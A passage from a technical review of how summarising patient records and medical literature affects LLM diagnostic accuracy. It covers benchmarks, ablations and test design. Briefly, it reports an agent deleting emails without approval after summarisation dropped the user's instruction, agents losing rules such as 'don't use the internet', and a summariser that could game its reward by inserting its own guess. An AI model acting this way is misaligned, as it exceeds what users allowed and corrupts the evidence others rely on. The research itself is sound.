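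Man and colleagues also find that, within each family, models of four to eight billion parameters preserve the most evidence for the computation they use. This measure is a poor guide for medicine, because Gemma-4-E4B scores well on it but loses evidence in three out of four cases.

**Longer summaries help strong models.** The default limit allowed more than twice the space the necessary facts needed, so lack of room doesn't explain most failures. Gemma-4-31B's score on parallel evidence still rose with length, from 33.3% at half the default to 57.6% at the default and 71.4% at double. The double-length summaries averaged only 203 tokens, a compression ratio of about 14. Llama-3.2-1B scored zero at all three lengths. Doubling the length raised BRIEF-Pro's score on conditional evidence from 19.9% to 63.9%, but its score on imbalanced evidence was still only 1.4%.

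**Summaries can lose more information when related facts are far apart.** In 400 parallel cases, the researchers moved the evidence for the two readings from adjacent positions to opposite ends of the text. Complete preservation fell from 43.5% to 38.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 31.1% to 26.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-4-E4B did worse when about half the text separated the evidence, but not when the evidence was at opposite ends. Before summarising a patient's chart, it might help to place an old allergy entry next to a later note that contradicts it, as long as both keep their dates.

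The general models had help from prompts that named the kind of evidence to preserve and included worked examples. Without the examples, Gemma-4-31B's score on conditional evidence fell from 71.2% to 45.4%. Letting it reason before writing, with the examples in place, raised its science score by about five points but lowered its parallel score by 11. In clinical use, it is rarely clear in advance which of these kinds of evidence a chart contains, and a real chart may contain all of them.

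These results have clear limits for medicine because none of the cases is clinical, the texts are far shorter than most charts, and the parallel and conditional settings use fictional names. With real patients, a model's medical knowledge could help it recognise that an old wrist operation matters, or lead it to add a typical finding that the patient never had.

The test did not include the largest frontier models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. They probably preserve more evidence, since larger models in the test tended to, but the results don't show how much more. The test also left out LLMLingua-2 and Provence, though Lei and Liu tested the outputs of both in a different way, with SELD.

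### Making the choice

If the evidence only has to shrink by half or so, sentence selection is the best starting point. It keeps the original wording, which a reviewer can find in the source, and the threshold can be set low enough to keep sentences of doubtful relevance. It is also fast. In a speed test on 50 questions by Chirkova and colleagues, RECOMP's selector took 12 seconds, Provence 25 and LLMLingua-2 38, while RECOMP's written summaries took 499.

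In KEEP-Bench, a strong general model did better than the small dedicated tools at compression of tenfold or more. The summary should be longer than seems necessary, since a hundred extra tokens cost very little. Adding fixed fields is useful for facts whose loss would be dangerous, such as allergies, current drugs and kidney function. The results on records give little reason to use token deletion on a patient's chart, and none to use it on laboratory results.

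One promising method is to number the sentences, ask a strong general model which ones matter, and have software copy those sentences unchanged. Chirkova and colleagues used much the same procedure to create Provence's training data. This method would use a large model's judgement while keeping the original wording, and the model would write less because it lists numbers instead of writing a summary. KEEP-Bench does not include this method, so a hospital would have to test it against a written summary.

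| Method | Original wording | Tracing to the source | Cost | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence selection by a small model | Kept in whole sentences | Easy | Low | Exceptions and context in neighbouring sentences |
| Sentence selection by a strong general model | Kept in whole sentences | Easy | Medium, mainly for reading | Probably similar, but less often (not tested in KEEP-Bench) |
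| Token deletion | Kept in fragments | Possible, but awkward to read | Low | Negations, conditions and links between facts |
| Written summary by a small dedicated model | Replaced | Hard without added links | Medium, and slow | Whole alternatives to the expected answer |
| Written summary by a strong general model | Replaced | Hard without added links | High | Single facts, qualifiers and distinctions between similar items |
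| Fixed fields | Kept only for copied values | Easy if each field links to its source | Medium to high, depending on the model | Anything without a field, and the order of events |

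## Testing how the summariser changes diagnostic accuracy

A summary that keeps more facts does not always lead to better diagnoses. *DistillNote* measured how well models could predict heart failure from summaries of hospital notes. Summaries almost 20 times shorter than the notes scored higher for factual accuracy than the other kinds but gave worse predictions. To find out how a summariser affects diagnoses, a hospital therefore has to run the same cases with and without it and count the correct diagnoses. Few studies have done this, and those that come close usually changed something else at the same time.

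### Deep-DxSearch with and without its summariser

The most relevant test comes from Deep-DxSearch, the system used in the lupus case. Zheng and colleagues trained its answering model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its many attempts. In the current version of their paper, the system's first diagnosis was correct in 42.2% of common-disease cases and 52.5% of rare-disease cases. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without the search tools, reached 23.0% and 34.0%.

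The summariser in the current version is Qwen-3-235B, a large open model. It condenses the literature but not the patient's description or the similar cases. As in the lupus case, it receives the query and a document without the patient's description, and keeps at most ten points. When it returns "no reference", the answering model cannot distinguish a useless document from one with a helpful sentence on something the query did not mention.

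Training changed only the answering model. In the first version of the paper, part of the score depended on how many words of the correct diagnosis appeared in the model's literature queries. This rewarded the model for searching for the right disease, and it may also have learnt to phrase its queries in ways that suited this particular summariser. The score did not directly reward the summariser for keeping the right facts.

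Zheng and colleagues then removed components of the system to see how results changed (an ablation). Without the summariser, top-1 accuracy (the share of cases in which the first diagnosis listed is correct) fell by 5.61 percentage points on rare diseases and 5.21 on common ones. According to the first version, the answering model received the raw retrieved text instead. They next removed the literature search, the disease guidelines and the similar patients in turn. The table adds up the changes reported in the first version so that every row shows the difference from the full system.

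| Evidence given to the answering model | Common diseases | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with summarised literature | 0 | 0 |
| Everything, with raw literature | −5.21 | −5.61 |
| Guidelines and similar patients, no literature | −1.42 | −2.89 |
| Similar patients only | −3.00 | −4.77 |
| No retrieved evidence | −14.78 | −22.23 |

Removing the literature lowered accuracy less than leaving it in unsummarised. On rare diseases, summarised literature added 2.89 points compared with no literature, while raw literature took away 2.72. About half of the summariser's apparent 5.61-point benefit therefore came from undoing harm caused by the raw text, which a simpler system could have avoided by not searching the literature. Similar patients, which the summariser does not process, affected accuracy far more than the literature did, summarised or raw.

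The current version makes this result less clear. Its extended table gives −2.72 for removing the literature search on rare diseases, while its main text puts the net decline at 1.1%. If the table measures the change against the full system, the conclusion barely changes. If it measures the change against the previous step, as the first version did, then even raw literature was helping the model. The first version describes its comparison in words, so it is the safer guide, but the disagreement leaves it uncertain how much of the summariser's effect comes from undoing harm and how much from adding benefit.

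### What the ablation leaves open

The value 5.61 appears in both versions, although the system changed between them. The first version used Qwen2.5-14B to answer and lists "Qwen-14B-Instruct or GPT-4o" as the summariser. The current version uses MedGemma-27B for its main results and Qwen-3-235B to summarise. The researchers probably carried the ablation over from the older system, in which case it doesn't measure how good the newer summariser is. The ablation figure in the first version shows only the system with and without summarisation, so it can't help in choosing between summarisers.

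In the first version, the team removed the components during training, so the model without a summariser was trained on raw text throughout. This is fairer than giving raw text to a model trained on summaries, but it compares two differently trained models. A hospital that buys a finished system and replaces its summariser could therefore see a larger or smaller effect.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the loss to limits on input length and to noise in the raw text. The length limit matters much less now. The PubMed abstracts in their collection average 164 tokens, so a million-token window would hold about 6,000 of them. Noise could still be a problem, since retrieved passages lowered even GPT-5.4's accuracy in Kim and colleagues' tests. But a filter might remove it as well as a summariser does, and the ablation doesn't include one.

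Some evidence was also lost before the test began, because in the first version GPT-4o extracted each patient's symptoms from a longer account. The data sets average roughly four to twelve symptoms per case. If GPT-4o left out a decisive finding, it was missing from every row of the table, so the ablation could not detect the loss. The result therefore applies to summaries of medical literature and provides no evidence that summarising a patient's record is safe.

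The net gain in accuracy also doesn't show how many correct diagnoses the summariser lost. The first version describes 500 rare-disease test cases, so 5.61 points is a net difference of about 28 patients. The summariser could have gained 28 correct diagnoses and lost none, or gained 128 and lost 100. In the second case, one patient in five would have been diagnosed correctly with the raw text but wrongly with the summary.

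An analysis of individual failures might have shown which was closer to the truth. In the current version, Zheng and colleagues sorted 216 failed cases into 12 categories, but none covers evidence lost in summarising, so any such case would have ended up under another cause. This mistake is easy to make when reading the answering model's log, because a model that never received a fact looks much like one that received it and did not use it.

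### An earlier test on patient records

Before Deep-DxSearch, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested summarisation on the records of 2,400 real patients with acute abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the bowel) or pancreatitis. The answering model started with the history of the illness and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans before diagnosing the patient.

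The three models, all based on Llama 2, could read only about 4,000 tokens, so the software summarised the case to make it fit. The table shows each model's accuracy and the change in percentage points when the researchers switched summarisation off.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average change | Change for diverticulitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 45.5% | −1.3 | −4.7 |
| OASST | 54.9% | −0.8 | −2.7 |
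| WizardLM | 53.9% | −0.5 | −3.5 |

Diverticulitis was the smallest group, with 257 patients, so the losses there equal about 12, 7 and 9 patients. If the averages weight each disease equally, diverticulitis accounts for nearly all of the loss for the first two models, and WizardLM did slightly better on the other three diseases without summaries.

These effects are also small compared with those of trivial changes to the prompt. When Hager and colleagues gave the models all the information at once and asked for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis", Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on diverticulitis rose by 7.0 points and WizardLM's on cholecystitis fell by 10.6. Reordering the same test results changed accuracy on one disease by up to 18 points. A summary changes both the wording and the order of the evidence, so it can alter a diagnosis even if it keeps all the information.

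Removing normal laboratory results generally improved accuracy, probably in large part because the models were very bad at reading laboratory results. Even when given the normal range, Llama 2 Chat recognised only 50.1% of high values and 26.5% of low ones. The filter in effect picked out the abnormal results for the models. Current models should rarely need this help, and they can read far more than 4,000 tokens. The study therefore offers little guidance on whether to summarise today, but its findings on wording and order still matter when designing a test.

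### Summaries tested on predictions

Newer studies vary the summary more systematically, but most of them test prediction rather than diagnosis. Their results may not apply to diagnosis, because Liu, Soni and Nguyen found that rephrasing notes can make diagnosis coding worse while readmission predictions stay about the same.

Yoon, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction*, changed only the instruction to the summariser. Mistral 7B, a small general model, wrote three summaries of each of nearly 24,000 psychiatric discharge notes from four American hospitals: a plain account, a list of risk factors for readmission, and a timeline. The researchers then trained a smaller model on each kind of summary to predict whether the patient would be readmitted within 30 days.

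To measure how much the instruction mattered, they ranked the patients by predicted risk under each version and compared the rankings. Their distance between two rankings is

d = (1 − τ) / 2,

where τ (Kendall's tau) is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. The distance therefore runs from 0 to 1. Some difference would arise even with identical summaries, because training a model involves chance. Yoon and colleagues measured this by training the predictor repeatedly on the same kind of summary with different random starting points. Rankings differed more between kinds of summary than between these repeats, so the three instructions had preserved different information.

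This is a good control, and few studies of summarisation have one. It accounts for random variation in training the predictor, but apparently not in writing the summaries. The variation between summaries could be substantial, since most of the regenerated summaries that Bodanki and colleagues compared did not keep the same meaning.

Combining the three kinds of summary gave better predictions than using only one. This suggests that a model making a diagnosis could be given two summaries of a record with different focuses, such as a timeline and a list of unexplained findings, since one may include a fact that the other leaves out. The study did not test whether this works for diagnosis.

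*RASPER* trains the summariser itself on the outcome. The system predicts either hospital readmission or the medicines a patient will receive at the next visit, using discharge notes and coded data such as earlier diagnoses. Its summariser, a two-billion-parameter model, first learns to imitate summaries by GPT-5.4 mini. It then writes its own, and a second model makes a prediction from them. The reward for each patient is

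reward = average of the five lowest earlier errors − current error,

so the summariser earns more when its summary leads to a better prediction than the best ones the system had previously made for that patient.

The table compares four versions on two large sets of American hospital records. AUROC is the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted than for one who was not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first number in each cell is for the older set, MIMIC-III, and the second is for MIMIC-IV.

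| Text given to the predictor | Readmission (AUROC) | Medicines (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw notes | 0.674 / 0.691 | 0.298 / 0.363 |
| Summary by GPT-5.4 mini | 0.689 / 0.708 | 0.309 / 0.371 |
| Summary by the small model after imitation only | 0.684 / 0.701 | 0.305 / 0.367 |
| Summary by the small model after outcome training | 0.704 / 0.725 | 0.326 / 0.388 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they compare the same small summariser before and after outcome training, which raised AUROC by 0.020 and 0.024. This was enough for the small summariser to overtake the larger model it had copied. How well a summariser writes general summaries is therefore a poor guide to how useful its summaries will be for a given task.

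The comparison with raw notes is harder to interpret because the notes may have been cut off. The settings limit a patient's combined summary to 512 tokens, with the latest visit first. If the same limit applied to the raw notes, the predictor probably received only the beginning of the most recent one. The gain from summarising would then show that 512 well-chosen tokens work better than the first 512, which is unsurprising, and would be little evidence of how summaries compare with the full text.

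Outcome training would carry extra risks in diagnosis. A disease that appears twice among thousands of training cases contributes almost nothing to the reward, so training does little to make the summariser keep the findings that identify it. The summariser could also raise its score by writing its own guess into the summary instead of the evidence. *RASPER* includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original summary style, which should limit this but can't rule it out.

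*Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* uses its rewritten passages for another task, answering medical exam questions. These questions usually describe the patient in a few well-chosen sentences and often list the possible answers, which a summariser can use to judge what matters. In an open diagnosis, the correct disease may not have occurred to anyone when the summariser runs.

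### Designing a summariser-swap experiment

A sound test keeps the cases, the retrieved text, the answering model and its instructions the same, and changes only what happens to the text between retrieval and diagnosis. It should include at least two summarisers, since a result from one may be specific to that model.

| Condition | What comparing it with the summary shows |
|---|---|
| Full text | The overall effect of summarising |
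| Original text cut to the length of each case's summary | Whether the choice of facts matters, or only the shorter input |
| Full text reworded by the summariser without shortening | How much of the effect could come from new wording |
| No retrieved evidence | Whether the model needs the evidence for these cases |
| A second run of the same summariser | How often diagnoses change by chance |

A summariser is worth using only if it leads to more accurate diagnoses than truncating the original text to the same length. The lengths have to match case by case, so if one patient's summary is 400 tokens and another's is 900, their original texts should be cut to 400 and 900 tokens. For literature, the simplest rule is to keep the highest-ranked passages until the space runs out. For a patient record, keeping the newest notes is reasonable, because a hospital without a summariser might well do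 the same.

Rewording needs its own control because models are sensitive to phrasing, as Hager and colleagues found. In their study of distorted summaries, Liu and colleagues compared each summary with a neutral rephrasing, so that any difference would reflect the distortion rather than a model's rewriting of the text.

Running the model without evidence helps show whether the test can detect information loss. Many rare-disease cases come from published reports, and a model trained on a report may give the correct diagnosis whatever the summariser removes. Zheng and colleagues tried to avoid this by including a data set released in June 2025, after the models they tested had been trained, but current models may well have been trained on it. Recent cases from a hospital's own records are safer because they are less likely to be in the training data.

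Systems that search repeatedly need two experiments. The first should replay the same stored search results in every condition. Otherwise, a summary can change the model's second query, which mixes the summariser's direct effect with the effect of retrieving different evidence. The second should let the system choose its own searches, as it will when used with patients. If a summariser does well on the stored results but badly when the system searches freely, its summaries probably lack clues that would have prompted a better search.

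A system like Deep-DxSearch complicates the comparison further because its answering model was trained with one summariser. A new summariser may look worse only because the model's queries suit the old one. Testing a general answering model alongside it would help, as would retraining the system for each summariser if the budget allows.

Graders should not know which experimental condition produced each diagnosis. They should record whether the correct disease came first, whether it appeared anywhere on the list, and whether the model missed a condition that needed urgent treatment. Zheng and colleagues also use a "hint" score, which counts cases in which the correct disease appears anywhere in the model's reasoning. If this score falls when a summariser is added, the summaries are probably removing the clues that lead the model to include the disease. If the score stays the same while accuracy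 falls, the summaries are more likely removing evidence that distinguishes the candidate diseases.

### Counting diagnoses gained and lost

Each patient goes through every condition, so the analysis can compare the patient's diagnosis with the full text directly with the same patient's diagnosis with the summary. Here are invented results for 800 common-disease and 200 rare-disease cases:

| Result | Common | Rare | All |
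|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with both | 440 | 70 | 510 |
| Correct only with the full text (lost) | 40 | 26 | 66 |
| Correct only with the summary (gained) | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Wrong with both | 248 | 94 | 342 |
| Accuracy with the full text | 60.0% | 48.0% | 57.6% |
| Accuracy with the summary | 64.0% | 40.0% | 59.2% |

Summarising the evidence raises overall accuracy by 1.6 points, but 66 patients who would have been diagnosed correctly without the summary no longer are, and accuracy on rare diseases falls by eight points.

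McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the cases in which the two conditions disagree:

z = (gained − lost) / √(gained + lost).

If the summary made no real difference, z would lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. The results are

- All cases: (82 − 66) / √148 ≈ 1.3
- Common diseases: (72 − 40) / √112 ≈ 3.0
- Rare diseases: (10 − 26) / √36 ≈ −2.7

The overall change in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the gain on common diseases and the loss on rare ones probably are not. The gain and the loss mostly cancel out in the total.

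Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. The 95% confidence interval for the change on rare diseases runs from −13.8 to −2.2 points. If the researchers had treated the two conditions as separate groups of 200 patients, the interval would have run from about −17.7 to +1.7, and they could not have ruled out that the summary was harmless.

The number of rare cases needed depends on how often the two conditions disagree and on the smallest loss worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a rough formula is

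n ≈ 7.84 × (share of cases that disagree) / (difference)².

In the example, the conditions disagree in 18% of rare cases. Detecting a five-percentage-point loss in accuracy would take about 565 rare cases, and detecting a two-point loss would take about 3,500. Most hospitals can't assemble that many, so they will have to pool cases with others or accept that the test can detect only large losses. They should choose the largest acceptable loss before seeing the results. Finding no significant difference in 50 rare cases would not rule out serious harm.

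Because rare diseases make up few of a clinic's cases, it makes sense to include more of them in the test set than the clinic would normally see. Zheng and colleagues did this by testing equal numbers of common and rare cases. The overall accuracy then has to be reweighted to match the real mix of patients. It also helps to report accuracy separately for cases whose decisive finding appears only once in the source, because diagnosing a common disease can depend on such a finding too.

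When a hospital compares several summarisers on one set of cases, the one that ranks first will do so partly by luck. Testing it on a second set, kept aside until the choice is made, gives a less biased estimate of diagnostic accuracy.

The 26 lost diagnoses are worth checking individually, because some may be due to chance. If a second run of the same summariser also changes some diagnoses in each direction, a single lost case is weak evidence that the summary caused the error. Running each of the 26 cases five times with the full text and five times with the summary would identify the patients whose diagnosis is reliably correct with the full text and reliably wrong with the summary. For those patients, the researchers can put the omitted passages back into the summary one at a time. If the correct diagnosis returns when the summary again mentions wrist surgery, they have found the evidence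 the summariser lost and can count the case under the category missing from the Deep-DxSearch failure analysis.

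## Instructing the summariser and keeping access to the source

When a hospital traces a missed diagnosis to a finding that the summariser dropped, the instruction is the easiest thing to change, but summarisers often omit information they were explicitly instructed to keep. It is safer to send the most important facts directly to the answering model and to let that model reopen the original text. Most tests of these measures used non-clinical text.

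### What to ask for

A summariser that is given only the query, like the one in Deep-DxSearch, should do better if it also gets a short description of the patient's case, though this is an untested inference. If the description names the leading diagnosis, the summariser may favour evidence for it, so the description should give findings and leave out the candidate diseases. The description also can't cover every later question. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary, so no summary is guaranteed to contain what a later question needs unless the summariser is given that question in advance.

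Allergies, current drugs, critical results, contraindications and unexplained abnormalities should reach the answering model whatever the query. The closest test, which is not clinical, suggests that telling the summariser to keep such facts works badly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, placed a user's standing instruction, such as never to send an email without approval, in conversations of about 100,000 tokens. When two models summarised ordinary chat logs, they kept 1.3% and 3.3% of these instructions. Explicitly asking the models to preserve them raised this to only 24.8% and 37.6%.

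Keeping standing instructions in a separate list worked much better. A small model read each user message as it arrived and copied any standing instructions to the list, which software then attached after the summary. This kept 90.3% of the instructions in the chat logs and over 93% in two other kinds of session. The chat logs were the hardest of the three, perhaps because each one joined more than a hundred shorter conversations. Success on one kind of text was also a poor predictor of success on another. With a prompt that had a heading for constraints, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the instructions in research sessions but only 6.7% in chat logs.

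Part of this is easier in medicine because record systems usually hold allergies and current drugs in their own fields, which software can copy without using a model. A rule can also pick out results that the laboratory marked as critical. Contraindications depend on the treatment being considered, and unexplained abnormalities require judgement, so a model will probably have to find both. Hospitals should expect it to miss these more often than software misses the other items.

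*Dual-stage and Lightweight Patient Chart Summarization for Emergency Physicians* (2025) describes a tool with a similar division. The tool lists three critical findings that matter whatever the complaint, then adds a paragraph about the current complaint. The division is sensible, but three findings are too few for a patient with a pacemaker, a blood thinner and two serious chronic illnesses. Allergies go in the complaint paragraph, and both parts draw only on the five sections of the record that best match the complaint, so an allergy recorded elsewhere can't appear in the summary. An always-keep list therefore needs its own search and should have no fixed limit on its length.

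The summary should copy each value exactly, with its unit, normal range and date. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 condense 2,000 drug facts, mostly measurements, to about 3,000 characters. Using that summary, the model answered 40% of the questions correctly and said it lacked the information to answer the rest. The questions probably favoured facts that had survived, because 40% of the 2,000 facts would be 800, too many to fit in 3,000 characters. When software stored each fact separately and looked it up by name, the system answered every question correctly. A clinical summariser could use the same idea by writing a reference to a laboratory result and letting software insert the value, although this suggestion rests on reasoning alone.

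The summary should also preserve any doubt or disagreement about the facts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a summary can turn "not checked" into "verified". A summariser can also add content that wasn't in the source. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found that most of 29 summarisation prompts from agent systems call for decisions and next steps, and that the agent can't distinguish a plan the summariser wrote from an established fact. A clinical instruction should instead require findings stated with their original degree of certainty, both sides of any conflict, and no new diagnoses. The prompt in Liu and colleagues' study called for this kind of hedging, and the low rate of added certainty they found gives some indirect support for the approach.

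Finally, the summary should show why something is missing. "Found negative" means that a note records the finding as absent, "not found" means that the search turned up no mention of it, and "not included for space" means that the notes mention it but the summary doesn't. Vera Zúñiga's artificial emergency cases support keeping "unknown" separate from "normal", but that study did not test these labels in a summary. A "not found" label should also include how much of the record the system searched. *EdgeMem* (2026) describes a memory system that answered "not mentioned" because its search had selected nothing, even though its store contained the evidence. "No allergy found, 23 of 400 notes searched" is more useful than "no allergy found", and software can supply the numbers.

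### A weak instruction rewritten

Liao and colleagues print the prompt they gave their summariser. They reasonably instruct the model not to guess, but they also instruct it to leave out anything uncertain. A suspected diagnosis is uncertain by definition, so a model that followed this instruction would remove it.

This example applies a shortened version of that prompt to the invented 74-year-old man with breathlessness. The instructions, outputs and added details are also invented.

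Weak instruction:

> Summarise what the notes say about this patient's heart failure. Be concise. Leave out anything uncertain.

Possible output:

> The patient has heart failure with thickened heart walls and a raised troponin. He takes apixaban and is allergic to penicillin.

Rewritten instruction:

> The patient is a 74-year-old man who has been short of breath for six months. The question is what is causing his heart failure.
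>
> - List the findings that bear on the question. Then list any abnormal result, operation or past illness that his known diagnoses do not explain, even if it seems unrelated.
> - Copy each value with its unit, normal range and date.
> - Keep qualifying conditions and expressions of doubt as written. If notes disagree, give both versions.
> - Label missing information "found negative", "not found" or "not included for space".
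> - Do not add diagnoses of your own.
> - End each line with the number of the source note.

Possible output, with the first line added by software:

> Drug list: apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Allergy list: penicillin. Notes searched: 412 of 412.
>
> - Heart scan, 2 March 2026: walls 15 mm thick (normal up to 10 mm), "infiltrative disease cannot be excluded" (note 398)
> - Troponin, 2 March 2026: 62 ng/L (normal below 14 ng/L), no cause given (note 399)
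> - No known diagnosis explains: carpal tunnel surgery on both wrists, 2019 (note 141)
> - Conflict: the allergy list includes penicillin, but he took amoxicillin in 2021 without a reaction (note 203)
> - Found negative: chest pain (note 398)
> - Not found: family history of heart disease
> - Not included for space: 180 blood pressure readings, 2014–2026

Infiltrative diseases include amyloidosis, so the second output contains two clues that the first one lost. It is several times longer but still short. A real summariser could drop the wrist surgery under either instruction, since it has to judge whether a known diagnosis explains the operation. The rewritten instruction could also produce clutter, because many 74-year-olds have a dozen unexplained findings. Only a test comparing the two instructions on real cases would show whether the new one improves diagnosis.

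### Reopening the original text

The note numbers in the second output are source pointers. If the answering model has a tool for opening notes, it can read the original account of the operation in note 141. This is called retrieval on demand.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) compared this approach with ordinary summarising on non-clinical text. An agent read a long document in parts and had to remember twelve facts. It recalled between 33% and 56% of them when each summary overwrote its memory, and about 95% when it could retrieve the original text. But the test questions specified which facts to look for, and a diagnostic system usually has to search without that guidance.

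The answering model also needs criteria for when to open a note. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), a model checks whether the summary explicitly contains the answer and searches the originals if it doesn't. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) has an agent reopen the source when a stored lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed attempt or disagrees with another lesson. A clinical system could similarly reopen the source before it recommends a dose or whenever the summary reports a conflict.

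Storing the originals achieves little by itself. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) examined a system that retained over 98% of the information needed for the answers but still failed, because it gave the answering model only a short note and no way to retrieve more. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to the full history by saving it to a file before each summary and including the file's location in the summary. This did not beat ordinary summarising on any of three sets of long programming and research tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one of them fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These agents could already recover much of what they needed from their own working files, so access to the source might help more with a patient's record.

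Retrieval on demand can't repair an omission if nothing prompts the model to search for the missing information. A summary that leaves out the wrist surgery also leaves out the pointer to note 141. Even when the model does search, it may search badly. In an example from *MemMA* (2026), a system trying to find out when someone visited a museum reworded the question five times and kept retrieving memories of parks and beaches.

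One partial remedy is to give the answering model the date and title of every note that the summary doesn't use. At about ten tokens each, a list of 400 notes would take 4,000 tokens. A title such as "Hand surgery, 2019" might prompt the model to check the note, but the list wouldn't reveal an operation mentioned only in the text of a routine clinic note. There appears to be no published test of how such a list affects diagnosis, so this suggestion also rests on reasoning alone.

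### AgentEHR

AgentEHR, which Liao and colleagues released in January 2026, tests a design that keeps the original evidence beside the summary. An agent receives a patient's identifier, a point in time and a task, then uses tools to search the hospital record. The six tasks are predicting diagnoses, laboratory tests, microbiology tests, prescriptions, procedures and transfers between units. In the main diagnosis set of 528 cases, the average record has about 3,000 entries covering a year. The agent chooses from 283 disease categories, of which about 12 apply to each patient.

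ReSum, the running-summary method described earlier, replaces the agent's history with a summary. The team's own method, RetroSum, keeps the full history and adds the summary to it. Every ten steps, the summariser rereads the distant history as well as the recent steps and the previous summary, so a laboratory result from step 5 can still enter the summary at step 30 if a later finding makes it relevant.

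RetroSum can also learn rules from its mistakes, using 100 training cases per task. For each case, a model compares the raw record, the summary and the correct answer. It looks for important evidence that the summary lost or distorted, and writes general rules for future summaries. A similar review produces rules for the agent. For a new patient, the system retrieves the rules from the most similar training case.

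In the table, the first number in each cell is the F1 score for diagnosis and the second is the average over all six tasks.

| Model | No summary | Running summary | RetroSum | RetroSum with learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.096 / 0.159 | 0.175 / 0.164 | 0.237 / 0.196 | 0.251 / 0.212 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.184 / 0.180 | 0.216 / 0.199 | 0.252 / 0.213 | 0.315 / 0.243 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.167 / 0.154 | 0.280 / 0.164 | 0.284 / 0.180 | 0.370 / 0.245 |
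| GPT-5-mini | 0.427 / 0.230 | 0.402 / 0.229 | 0.402 / 0.243 | 0.413 / 0.261 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.384 / 0.250 | 0.382 / 0.224 | 0.427 / 0.261 | 0.473 / 0.288 |

RetroSum had the best average for every model, but GPT-5-mini diagnosed best with no summary. The paper's headline gain of "up to 29.16%" is the relative increase in Qwen3-30B's average, which rose by about 0.05, from 0.164 with running summaries to 0.212 with RetroSum and learned rules. On patients with less common conditions, the same model's diagnosis score rose from 0.181 to 0.195 with RetroSum, and to 0.233 when the learned rules were added.

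The ablation, also on Qwen3-30B, separates the two changes. Letting only the summariser reread the history barely changed the diagnosis score, from 0.175 to 0.176. Letting only the agent keep its history raised the score to 0.226, and making both changes raised it to 0.237. **Letting the agent keep the original evidence therefore achieved about four-fifths of the combined gain by itself.** However, when the system summarised every 15 steps or more, the summariser's rereading mattered more.

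Adding learned rules for the summariser alone raised the diagnosis score from 0.237 to 0.244, while rules for the agent alone raised it to 0.251. The paper tests statistical significance only against running summaries, so the small gain from the summariser's rules could be due to chance.

Some of the printed rules are sensible, such as always giving an abnormal value with its unit and reference range, but others are dangerous. One is to infer additional illnesses from a history of substance use, which encourages summarisers to invent diagnoses. The same set of rules treats F17200, the code for nicotine dependence, as a sign of barbiturate use. A hospital could use this method on its own lost diagnoses, but a clinician should review every rule first.

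RetroSum also used fewer input tokens, averaging 0.42 million per case, compared with 0.70 million for running summaries and 2.06 million without summaries. Its agents usually finished within 20 to 40 steps, while agents with running summaries often reached the 100-step limit, apparently because they kept searching for information they had lost.

AgentEHR's diagnosis scores partly measure the easier task of finding and coding diagnoses already in the record. In the one complete case the paper prints, the agent opened a discharge summary that already listed the patient's cancer, blood clot and thyroid disease, then matched them to the official categories. AgentEHR is therefore better evidence about this task than about reaching new diagnoses.

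### What long agent runs drop

When summaries replace the history, some kinds of information are lost faster than others. Salle and colleagues gave programming agents three rules: don't copy the reference program, don't use the internet, and write original code. Although the summariser was explicitly instructed to include lasting constraints, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise may reflect the mix of models, because GPT-5.3-Codex summarised most often and omitted the most rules (2.73 per summary, versus 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6).

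In 44 real programming sessions, summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build but 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. The closest medical equivalents are contraindications and treatments that a patient has refused. If clinical summaries follow the same pattern, an agent working from them would be more likely to miss these limits than the treatment plan itself.

Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before summarisation, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction immediately after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13, so even a fact on an always-keep list may not change what the model does.

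Unusual choices also seem to be easily lost in summarising. Zahn and Chana put 20 deliberately non-standard decisions in a long conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. Of these, 91% remained after one round of summarising, 62% after two and 46% after three, and the model continued with the defaults. A patient who takes an unusual dose for a good reason would face the same risk.

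Two clinical studies found related losses. *TrajOnco* (2026) looks for early signs of cancer by passing a running summary of the record from one agent to the next. Early events tended to fade or become too general by the end, so its developers added a store of dated events that the final agent reads alongside the summary. In *ClinTraceBench* (2026), a summary and two memory systems usually kept a laboratory result but recovered at most 5.3% of the links to a diagnosis that the researchers had inserted in the source. Instructions should therefore require the summariser to keep each result together with the doctor's explanation of it.

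A summary built from an earlier one can't restore what the earlier one lost, so the safest approach is to rebuild each summary from the original notes. In one of the comparison methods that *ReLMem* (2026) describes, a model instead writes a new patient summary after each visit, using only the previous summary and the latest visit.

### Summaries written in advance

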